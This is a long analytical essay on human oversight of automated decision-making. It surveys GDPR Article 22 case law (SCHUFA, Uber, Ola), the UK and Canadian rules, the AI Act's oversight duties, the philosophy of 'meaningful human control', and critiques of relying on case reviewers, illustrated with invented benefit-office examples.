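5. *Are there safeguards?* Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards of its own.
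6. *Does the decision use sensitive data, such as health records?* If so, the organisation also needs her explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards.

Article 22 therefore relies on a human reviewer at two points. If a reviewer takes part before the decision is made, the article does not apply. If no one does, a reviewer may have to intervene afterwards. The article does not define either role. The Article 29 Working Party, the body of national data protection authorities that first issued guidance on the GDPR, clarified some of what is required. Green reports that it told organisations that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

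Suppose an investigator gives one claimant's file a hurried but genuine reading and signs the suspension, while the software suspends another claimant with no human involvement. Oddly, only the second claimant can use Article 22 to demand that a person look at her case. The first must rely on whatever appeal the benefit system offers, because a person was already involved in the decision, even if that did little to help her.

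A human-on-the-loop design is harder to classify, because an investigator who can veto every suspension on the list may open only five files. No one reviewed the other claimants' cases, so their suspensions appear to be solely automated. Article 22 has no wording on unused vetoes, but if the power to step in counted as involvement, an organisation could comply by employing someone who never reviews a case.

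### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) on whether a credit score itself falls under Article 22. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, but it gave only a general description because it treated its method as a trade secret. When the data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, she sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions itself, because its customers did.

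The court's answer, in December 2023, was that it can. Its reasoning had three parts:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, wide enough to cover the calculation of a probability about someone's ability to pay.
2. The calculation was automated, and it affected her significantly. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".
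3. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would lose protection. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, while the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the EU court's SCHUFA ruling, a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it. SCHUFA could still rely on an exception, and according to The National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, the EU court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid one.

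The ruling shifts attention from whether a person handled the file to how much the score determined the outcome. The second question is better because a bank clerk who refuses everyone below a cut-off adds no judgment of their own. But the court did not specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly", and the rate at which people follow the score is not enough to settle this.

Two banks might each refuse 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants. At one, staff read every application and approve two people whose low scores result from somebody else's debts. At the other, staff read none and approve two by accident. Only the first bank has a working review, but the refusal rate doesn't show this. A very accurate score makes a working review even harder to detect, because if 98 of the 100 would default, a perfect reviewer would also agree with the score 98 times.

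The difference between the banks matters a great deal for the claim that a human made the decision, though it may not matter for the applicant's right to an explanation, since SCHUFA holds the information in both cases. To tell the banks apart, a court would have to look at what the staff read, how long they spent on it and why they departed from the score.

### Token review at Uber and Ola

Dutch courts had to decide whether human involvement was meaningful when several ride-hailing drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply because its staff had investigated the cases first. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2023, holding that the human role had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its staff knew or were qualified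 to judge, and nobody had heard the drivers' side.

In effect, the appeal court put the burden of proof on the organisation, and Uber could not meet it just by pointing to a staffed department. The court also gave weight to contact with the driver, which makes sense because, like a phone call to the benefit claimant, it can reveal facts that the software lacked. But the ruling did not turn these points into a general test, so an organisation still cannot tell from it whether, say, ten minutes with a file and a written reply from the driver would be enough.

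The drivers' case against Ola, a rival platform, was simpler. Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid, and the district court found in 2021 that no person took part in these deductions. The drivers lost much less than a livelihood, but the court considered a penalty on their pay significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, the case began with a complaint that a French human rights association filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. The case covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*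 (2026) places the conduct between 2018 and 2022.

The regulator found no human intervention, so it did not need to settle how much would have been enough. It treated a temporary block pending investigation as a decision with significant effects, because a blocked driver cannot earn. This reasoning counts against the argument that such a block is only a precaution and that the real decision comes later, when a person investigates. An agency that suspended benefits first and reviewed them a month later would face the same objection.

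Uber is appealing. According to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a firm that trains organisations in compliance, Uber calls the amount disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. Hennis proposes three tests for a real review: the reviewer can reach a different outcome and does so often enough to prove it, sees why the software flagged this person, and has the time, training and standing to disagree. The last two tests are sensible. Counting overrides is riskier, because a firm can raise its override rate by reversing decisions at random, and good software may rarely need to be overridden.

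Hennis also argues that a company cannot leave human involvement to its software supplier, because the duty falls on whoever decides about the person. That is right for a company like Uber that blocks its own drivers. After SCHUFA, however, a supplier that calculates a score about a named person may also have duties under Article 22 if its customers rely on the score heavily enough.

### Attempts to rewrite the rule

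The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. One change concerned the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. A lender might automate loan decisions because this is faster, but an applicant could argue that automation isn't "necessary" if a human could have made the same decision. The Commission wanted the article to state that the exception can still apply in such cases.

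The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, wavered on the proposal. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that a later text, from May, restored much of the rewrite. That version kept the "right not to be subject" wording, and with it the prohibition in principle from SCHUFA. It moved the clarification about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself. Barczentewicz, whose think tank had argued for the Commission's reforms, regards this as a loss. He also notes that the text would have the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, specify criteria for decisions under Article 22.

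The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A month later, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, 2026) explained that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had also adopted a position. Article 22 therefore remained unamended in late November 2026.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has already replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation cases in which involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

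The Act puts into statute what the regulators had said in guidance, so a British company can no longer argue that any human signature is enough. But Parliament did not define "meaningful" or specify what the reviewer must know or do. The one factor it listed concerns the profile's influence on the decision, much as in SCHUFA.

The Act also makes the question less decisive. It generally permits solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where they involve sensitive data, as long as the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most of these decisions in Britain, the law therefore relies on human review on request. This may be enough for people who want to contest a result, but it does little for someone who thinks a person should have considered her case before the decision was made.

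### Discretion as permission

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal agencies must assess a system's likely impact in advance, and their duties increase with that impact. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact require specific points for human intervention during the process, and a human must make the final decision. At lower impact levels, an agency can fully automate the decision.

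This rule is more practical than Article 22 in one respect, because an agency knows before it launches a system whether it will need reviewers. It also leaves less room for argument about after-the-fact review, since a person must make the final decision. But an official who makes that decision with no time and only a score of 0.71 to go on would satisfy the wording. The rule assumes that officials who have the power to decide will use real judgement, and it does not set out what they must consider or how an agency should check that the intervention points work.

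American courts have used judges' discretion to justify the contested use of risk scores in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The judge had referred to his high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again within two years. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a formula its owner kept secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

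The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge. It reasoned, roughly, that a defendant has a right to an individualised sentence, and that a score would violate this right if it determined the sentence. In the court's view, a judge who treats the score as one consideration among several, and can disregard it, still makes an individual decision. The court therefore allowed judges to use the score if it does not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and if they can give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required written warnings about the tool, including that its method was secret and that some studies had raised questions about how it classified minority offenders.

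The court's reasoning is weakest where it assumes that a judge who is free to disregard a score can also weigh it properly. A general warning that COMPAS may be inaccurate doesn't help a judge tell whether it is inaccurate about Loomis. She may rely a little less on every score, accurate or not, or carry on as before. Requiring independent reasons for the sentence is a stronger protection, but it is weaker if the judge saw the score before looking for those reasons. The court left judges to decide how much weight to give a score, and nobody outside the courtroom can easily check whether a judge would have passed the same sentence without it.

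Indiana's highest court had reasoned similarly in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), when it left it to trial judges to give such tools "appropriate weight". Agencies and vendors make the same argument outside the courts. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, acknowledged that the tool can make mistakes and told users to encourage staff to override it where appropriate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores calls about possible child neglect, expected few if any unintended harms because its workers were willing to use their own discretion.

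Green found this emphasis on discretion in all ten documents about the American risk tools. Each document uses the promise of a human override to address the objection that the algorithm may be wrong. How well an override addresses that objection depends on which outputs people override. Legal argument can't establish this, but field studies of judges can help.

### What the AI Act requires an overseer to be able to do

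The EU's AI Act takes a different approach from Article 22. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision, and sets out what an overseer must be in a position to do. Software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits is on the list of high-risk uses, so the invented agency's fraud score would probably be covered, if so simple a formula counts as AI under the Act. The company that provides the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In proportion to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

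- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its outputs;
- interpret the outputs correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The organisation that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these duties cover most of what the "meaningful" policies require. They also apply to more than single decisions. For example, an investigator who notices that flags have doubled in a flooded town should be able to stop the software altogether.

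Article 14 still assumes that the investigator can oversee the system effectively if she knows about automation bias and understands the score. But she can remember her training on automation bias and still rely on the score just as much, and she can interpret a score of 0.71 correctly without knowing whether the claimant is honest. The article requires effective oversight but sets no error rate, minimum time per file or other test of effectiveness. It also does not require anyone to review each output, so an agency could comply with Article 14 and still make solely automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits.

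Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a station camera against a database, has a stricter rule. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone may act on it.

The requirement that reviewers work "separately" matters because a second reviewer catches fewer errors when both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only about 9 (100 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the same 30 lookalikes fool both reviewers, all 30 false matches will get through, as they would with one reviewer. The number will probably fall between 9 and 30 if both examine the same blurred image or one can see the other's verdict. The rule also does nothing for people whom the system should have matched but did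 not, because reviewers see only the matches it produces.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the people whom a mistake would harm most may have only one reviewer checking the system's result.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the listed high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a separate part of the Omnibus. The Council adopted that part on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), and it has since entered into force. Barczentewicz reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include benefits and remote biometric identification,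 and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

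## Meaningful human control: systems that respond to human reasons

Lawmakers can require a person to take part in a decision, but they struggle to specify how much that person must contribute. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had the same difficulty in the early 2010s. Philosophers who took up the problem focused more on what the system responds to and who understands it than on the person's place in the process.

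### From weapons talks to a theory

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention after launch. Critics argued that such weapons could not distinguish civilians from combatants as the laws of war require, and that letting a machine decide who dies is wrong in principle. They also feared a "responsibility gap", in which a weapon does something that would normally be a war crime and nobody is responsible. Article 36, a British campaign group, responded by demanding "meaningful human control", the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them.

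The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it was so loosely defined. In *Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 briefing paper for United Nations talks, Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still had to define the concept together. They suggested some elements, which Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists as reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, a chance to intervene in time and mechanisms for accountability. States in the talks agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but the consensus goes no further, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*.

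Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to explain what meaningful human control is. One dispute shows why they thought a theory was necessary. Some lawyers and ethicists held that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others replied that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control even if no operator takes part in the attack. Without an account of what control is, neither side could show that the other was wrong.

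The two philosophers, like Baum and Laux later, denied that having a person in the loop is enough, partly because an operator may be able to influence only the least important parts of a process.

### Guidance control

Their theory builds on an older debate about when people are responsible for their own actions. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if everything they do has causes. In 1998 two compatibilists, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, argued that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that led to it, such as her ordinary deliberation, meets two conditions:

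- The mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and lead her to act on it.
- The mechanism is her own. She has taken responsibility for it, meaning that she sees that her decisions affect the world, sees that others may have moral reactions to her because of this, and bases both views on evidence.

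Suppose a man with severe agoraphobia sees someone collapse in the street. He knows that he ought to help and could do so safely, but his fear keeps him indoors. He lacks guidance control because he cannot act on a reason he recognises. A brainwashed person fails the ownership condition instead. She may respond to reasons very well, but she does so through a mechanism that someone else implanted. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random mechanism, and so remains responsible for the result.

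To test a mechanism, one imagines circumstances with different reasons and asks whether the behaviour would have changed. The test concerns the mechanism's dispositions, so it doesn't matter whether the person could have brought those circumstances about.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people who act through machines, drawing on philosophers who regard tools as part of the mind. If an agency acts through a fraud score, the mechanism behind its action includes the formula, the screen and the staff. Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions, suitably adapted, then apply to this whole mechanism.

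### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition adapts the idea of reason-responsiveness. It requires a decision-making system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to whichever human moral reasons are relevant in the circumstances. The requirement applies even if many devices or layers of software stand between a person and the result.

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the facts. This means that the person would not hold the belief if it were false, and would still hold it if circumstances were slightly different but it remained true.

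A system can fail this test while giving the right answers. One image classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies, sorted new photographs correctly, but it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures and none of the husky pictures. It would therefore have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A system under meaningful human control has to track both facts and reasons. For example, a weapon must detect whether children are present at the target and, if they are, hold fire because its commander regards their presence as a reason not to attack. If it detects the children and attacks anyway, it tracks the fact but not the reason.

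The tracing condition adapts ownership. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must satisfy both of these requirements:

1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of how the system affects the world and the role she occupies.

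She therefore needs technical knowledge and must also accept that she is partly accountable for the system's results. The name "tracing" comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver is incapable of driving carefully at the time of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, responsibility for an automated decision may lie with a designer or manager who made a choice months before.

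The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, which leaves a responsibility gap.

### Two benefit offices

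Consider two invented counties, Alder and Birch, that use software to look for false benefit claims.

Alder's software learned from old fraud cases. One office, the last to accept paper forms, had once run a long campaign against fraud, so an unusual share of the proven cases happened to be on paper. The resulting formula is:

*z* = −4 + 3.0 × (claimed on paper) + 1.9 × (declared income differs from tax record)

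Suppose two claimants' declared incomes differ from their tax records by the same amount. The one who used a paper form scores 0.71, and the one who applied online scores 0.11. Alder's threshold is 0.7, so the software flags only the first. An official must sign every flag before payments stop, but she sees only a name and a score for each, and she signs them all.

Alder has a human in the loop but fails the tracking condition. Switching to a paper form changes the result, although nobody thinks using paper is a reason to stop someone's income. A letter proving that an employer reported the wrong wages would not change the result, because neither the formula nor the official takes it into account. Alder probably fails the tracing condition too. The official knows that people will blame her but doesn't know what affects the score, while the analysts who built the formula think of her as the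 decision-maker.

In Birch, no official opens individual files. The software compares incomes with tax records, sends the claimant and the employer a request to explain any difference, and closes the case if their records explain it. Otherwise it suspends payments. The head of fraud control chose these rules. She knows roughly how many honest people still have their payments suspended, tests the software every month with altered records, and accepts that someone who cannot pay the rent as a result may rightly blame her.

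Birch meets both conditions, tracking and tracing, without anyone in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that control doesn't require a person to be close to the outcome in space or time, so on their account the lack of a case reviewer is no reason to deny that Birch has control. But they present the two conditions only as necessary, so meeting both doesn't prove that Birch has it.

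The official who reviews Alder's flags could still bring it under human control by phoning claimants and cancelling the flags that were based on the paper form. The whole arrangement, including her, would then respond to better reasons. Review helps to the extent that it makes outcomes depend on the right things. Birch could stop being under human control without any change to its software. If the head of fraud control retired and her successor never learned how the system worked, perhaps nobody would meet the tracing condition.

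Unlike output review, this account therefore does not assume that someone can look at an output before it takes effect, or that checks on single cases add up to control of the system. But it demands a lot of whoever is responsible for the whole system. It also does nothing to ensure that claimants in Birch are considered individually, and data protection law might prohibit the county's arrangement as solely automated decision-making.

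### From conditions to design

The instruction to "track the relevant moral reasons" doesn't tell an engineer what to build. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to make tracking more specific for cars that can switch between a human driver and an automated one. They arranged reasons on a proximity scale. Suppose a car steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway. She wants to go home so that she can have an early night and do her job well tomorrow. Her intention to steer right is a proximal reason, simple and close in time to the action, while her career plans are distal. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, places society's values and norms at the distal end.

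In a benefit office, an investigator's wish to close a file before lunch is a proximal reason, and the legislature's aim of supporting people who qualify is a distal one. The two can conflict if, for example, the investigator has a monthly target, because software that responds smoothly to her wishes will then frustrate the purpose of the law. The scale helps a designer notice this conflict, but it does not determine which reason should take priority.

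Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned both conditions into four properties that designers could work towards. One of their two examples is a hiring tool. Applicants record answers to set questions on video, and software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity. It learned to do this from interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software compiles the list of those who go through. Neither side receives an explanation. The four properties would require the following:

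- *An explicit moral domain.* Designers state the conditions under which the system can work and those under which it ought to. For the hiring tool, this could include the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. The system then has to stay within those limits.
- *Compatible representations.* The people and the software need a similar picture of the task and of each other's limits. If the employer means one thing by "teamwork" and the software has learned another from old performance reviews, the scores will not respond to the employer's reasons.
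- *Ability and authority that match responsibility.* Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who merely signs off the tool's recommendations has the authority to hire but has lost much of the ability to judge. This property overlaps with the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz's group requires.
- *Links between human and machine actions.* Whoever sets the pass mark should be aware of her moral responsibility when she sets it. Later, anyone who examines a rejection should be able to find the human decisions that led to it.

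Such links require organisations to log those decisions, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge may be more than the original tracing condition demanded. They think a system that completely lacks even one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may still fall short. Each property is a matter of degree, and they do not say how much of each is enough because they think answering that requires a close study of the particular setting.

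### Whose reasons?

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they are, so they might be an operator's, a programmer's or a legislator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore accept that a weapon is under meaningful human control even if a commander uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. By the same logic, a minister who deliberately aimed fraud checks at the people least likely to appeal would have meaningful control over the checking system.

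They reply that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. In both cases it is at least clear who is culpable. This answer is fair but fits poorly with their definition, which refers to the moral reasons *relevant in the circumstances*. The commander's weapon fails to track those reasons if the laws of war determine which ones are relevant, and if her own aims determine it, the word "moral" adds very little to the definition.

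Later critics found an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is whatever leads someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alder's official may believe that people who use paper forms cheat more. Her belief could motivate her to stop their payments, but the form is still a bad reason to do so. The theory needs normative reasons, because people with addictions and phobias also respond to motivating reasons, yet they lack control.

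Choosing normative reasons can also prevent tracking from identifying who is responsible. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reason to prevent suffering. If Birch's software responds to the hardship that a suspension would cause, it tracks a reason that the head of fraud control shares with her programmers, the minister and everybody else.

Defenders of the account have three options. They could deny that moral reasons are shared in this way, which would commit them to one side of a long dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support they took from Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could use tracking only to judge how the system behaves, and use tracing to identify who is responsible for it. The last option requires them to give up the least. The head of fraud control is responsible for Birch's software because she understood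 it and accepted the role, whether or not the reasons it responds to are especially hers.

### One phrase for several ideas

Another complaint is that people use "meaningful human control" to mean different and sometimes incompatible things. "Meaningful" may describe the control, which must then be more than a token signature. It may describe the person, since perhaps only a radiologist can sensibly supervise software that reads scans. Some people apply it to the subject matter and hold that humans should keep control over the meaningful questions in life, such as what makes a good film. The human may be a designer, an operator, a government or the person the system assesses. Each might control the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use the system at all.

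More control for one of these people can mean less for another. If Alder gave its officials wide discretion, they would gain control over outcomes, but claimants would find it harder to predict what might make them lose their benefits. So two auditors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether Alder was under meaningful human control.

Roff and Moyes saw this openness as an advantage because it gave states room to negotiate. That is a good reason for an open phrase in diplomacy, but a county buying software needs a specification. Calvert observes that interpretations have diverged and proposes shared principles to bring them together. A simpler precaution would be for anyone using the phrase to say who should control what.

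### Can anyone measure tracking?

A system that must respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably" needs a test. Alder could take 1,000 old claims, switch only the entry for paper or online, and count how many flags appear or disappear. It could then change something that should matter, such as a corrected wage record, and count how many decisions stay the same. A high count in either test would show that the system was tracking the wrong things.

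Somebody has to suspect a trait before testing it, and some traits, such as which form a person used, are easy to overlook. The software also cannot respond to facts it has no field for. If a claimant missed a deadline because her mother had died, changing the existing fields will not show whether the system would treat that as an excuse.

Research on automated driving has gone further, especially on tracing. Calvert describes earlier work in which he and his colleagues scored how much meaningful control each person connected with an automated car could exert over it. A Delft doctoral thesis by Suryana (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, addresses tracking.

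Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that measurement can settle whether a system is under meaningful human control, because morally relevant factors are hard to quantify and people disagree about them. They seem right, since anyone measuring how well a system tracks human reasons must first decide which reasons count. Two counties that decide differently could score the same software differently. Such tests are better for identifying clear failures than for confirming success.

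### From targets to probabilities

An account designed for weapons may also fit statistical scores badly. Whether children are present at a target is a fact about one place at one moment, which a good enough sensor could detect. A fraud score is a probability, and 29 of every 100 people who score 0.71 are honest. Nozick's condition requires that the system would have treated a person differently if the facts about her had been different. The system fails this condition for those 29 people because their honesty does not appear in the record.

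On a strict reading, then, no such score tracks honesty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven anticipate this and do not exclude probabilistic tools. In their view, a tool qualifies if it responds to the world well enough for its purpose. Someone may need to set a reasonable threshold for "well enough", as the agency does for flagging claims.

Their answer is more convincing if tracking applies to the whole arrangement, including what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a request for bank statements, many honest claimants can clear themselves, and the final result matches the truth more closely than the score did. If the flag stops payments at once, the result can reflect only the record. One agency could therefore have meaningful control over a score that another agency uses without it.

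The tracking condition can also expose faults in scores that tests of accuracy miss. Suppose people in a county's poorest district do submit more false claims, and a formula that includes the district predicts fraud slightly better. The county may still decide that living there is no reason to suspect anyone. A calibration test would favour the formula, but the tracking condition would count against it. This is a good reason to apply the account to scores, although the county must first decide which predictive facts are acceptable grounds for suspicion.

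### Decision support and recommendations

*Human-controllable AI* (2025), a book chapter, extends the term beyond weapons and cars to AI in general and holds that people must understand how a system makes its decisions. This is easy with Alder's two-line formula but very hard with a model that has millions of parameters. The original tracing condition is more practical here because it requires an understanding of what the system can do and what effects it may have. The head of fraud control could gain this understanding from good test results without following each calculation.

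Calvert reviewed defence, automated driving and healthcare, where software already suggests diagnoses and treatments. He found no explicit framework for applying meaningful human control in healthcare, and his explanation was that a support system always has a clear human controller. But on the philosophical account, having someone in charge is not enough for meaningful control. A doctor who accepts a tool's diagnoses without knowing what they respond to is in much the same position as Alder's official. The account may be most useful for decision support, because the doctor's signature makes a loss of control easy to miss.

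Recommender systems have received less attention. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list applications to truck convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation, but none to ranking a feed. The proximity scale would suit that problem. A viewer's wish at midnight to see one more episode is a proximal reason, and her wish to be rested for work is a distal one. A service that ranks videos by expected viewing time responds to the first and may not respond to the second at all. Since nobody approves each recommendation, meaningful control would require a ranking that could respond to both, and someone at the company who knew how the ranking affected people's sleep and accepted that those people might blame her for it.

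## Oversight by institutions rather than by case reviewers

Lawmakers could regulate how agencies decide whether and how to use an algorithm, instead of treating case reviewers as the main safeguard. Green argued for this approach, called institutional oversight, in the same article that surveyed 41 oversight policies. One reason to consider it is that the person in control may not review individual cases. In the invented county of Birch, the head of fraud control had the best claim to be in control but never opened a claimant's file.

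### Why requiring a reviewer might make things worse

Green's objection is to relying on output review. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments want to use algorithms for decisions that they would not trust an algorithm to make alone, because it may be inaccurate, biased or unable to take account of someone's circumstances.
2. They answer this worry by requiring a person to review the output. That is a good answer only if reviewers can usually tell which outputs to reject.
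3. Most of the research suggests that they cannot. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and sometimes add biases of their own.
4. Requiring a reviewer therefore leaves most of the danger in place.
5. It also makes the danger easier to accept, because officials, judges and the public believe that somebody is checking.
6. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is the nearest person to blame, although the agency's leaders and the vendor chose the tool and designed the process around it.
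7. Lawmakers should therefore stop treating a reviewer as a reason to permit an algorithm, and should scrutinise the decision to adopt it.

Green defends the claim about false security by asking why anyone would want frequent overrides. Green argues that if officials doubt an algorithm's accuracy, they should improve it or stop using it, and that they should do the same if it leaves out an important factor. This is persuasive for common omissions, since an agency whose formula ignores recent illness can add a field for it. It is less persuasive for circumstances so rare that nobody would think to add one.

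He finds the same false comfort in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court allowed judges to see risk scores but not to let them determine a sentence. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a judge cannot follow the court's instruction to benefit from the score without being influenced by it.

The weakest step in Green's argument is from "reviewers don't remove the danger" to "requiring them makes matters worse". It assumes that agencies would face more resistance if they could not point to a reviewer. Michigan's experience suggests otherwise. The state ran much of its MIDAS fraud system without reviewers, and promised to involve a person in every fraud determination only after a class-action lawsuit. Green shows that officials use reviewers to defend their tools, but not how many tools they would have given up without that defence.

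Part of his argument doesn't depend on how well reviewers perform. He thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, are unjust even when the software is accurate. Even perfect reviewers would do harm in these cases, by making the practice look respectable.

### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a tool into use.

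Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology. The design of a system and the way journalists report accidents can produce this result without anyone planning it.

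Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open, and water drained out of the system. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. No instrument directly showed the level of the cooling water either, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

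Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. She argues that the blame the operators received did not match the control they had. Sterz and her co-authors would say that the operators had causal power, since they could switch the pumps off, but lacked epistemic access.

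A few famous accidents show that this happens, but not how often. They also don't show that automation causes it, because organisations have always found it convenient to blame junior staff.

Crootof and colleagues describe a case in which an official investigation reached the same kind of verdict as the newspapers. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without noticing. The screen showed which station was steering, but in very small type. The Navy found the captain at fault, charged him with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Later, after surveying its crews, it decided to replace the touchscreens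 with wheels and throttles. So an institution can learn about problems that no single operator could have fixed, but it can also clear itself of blame before it does.

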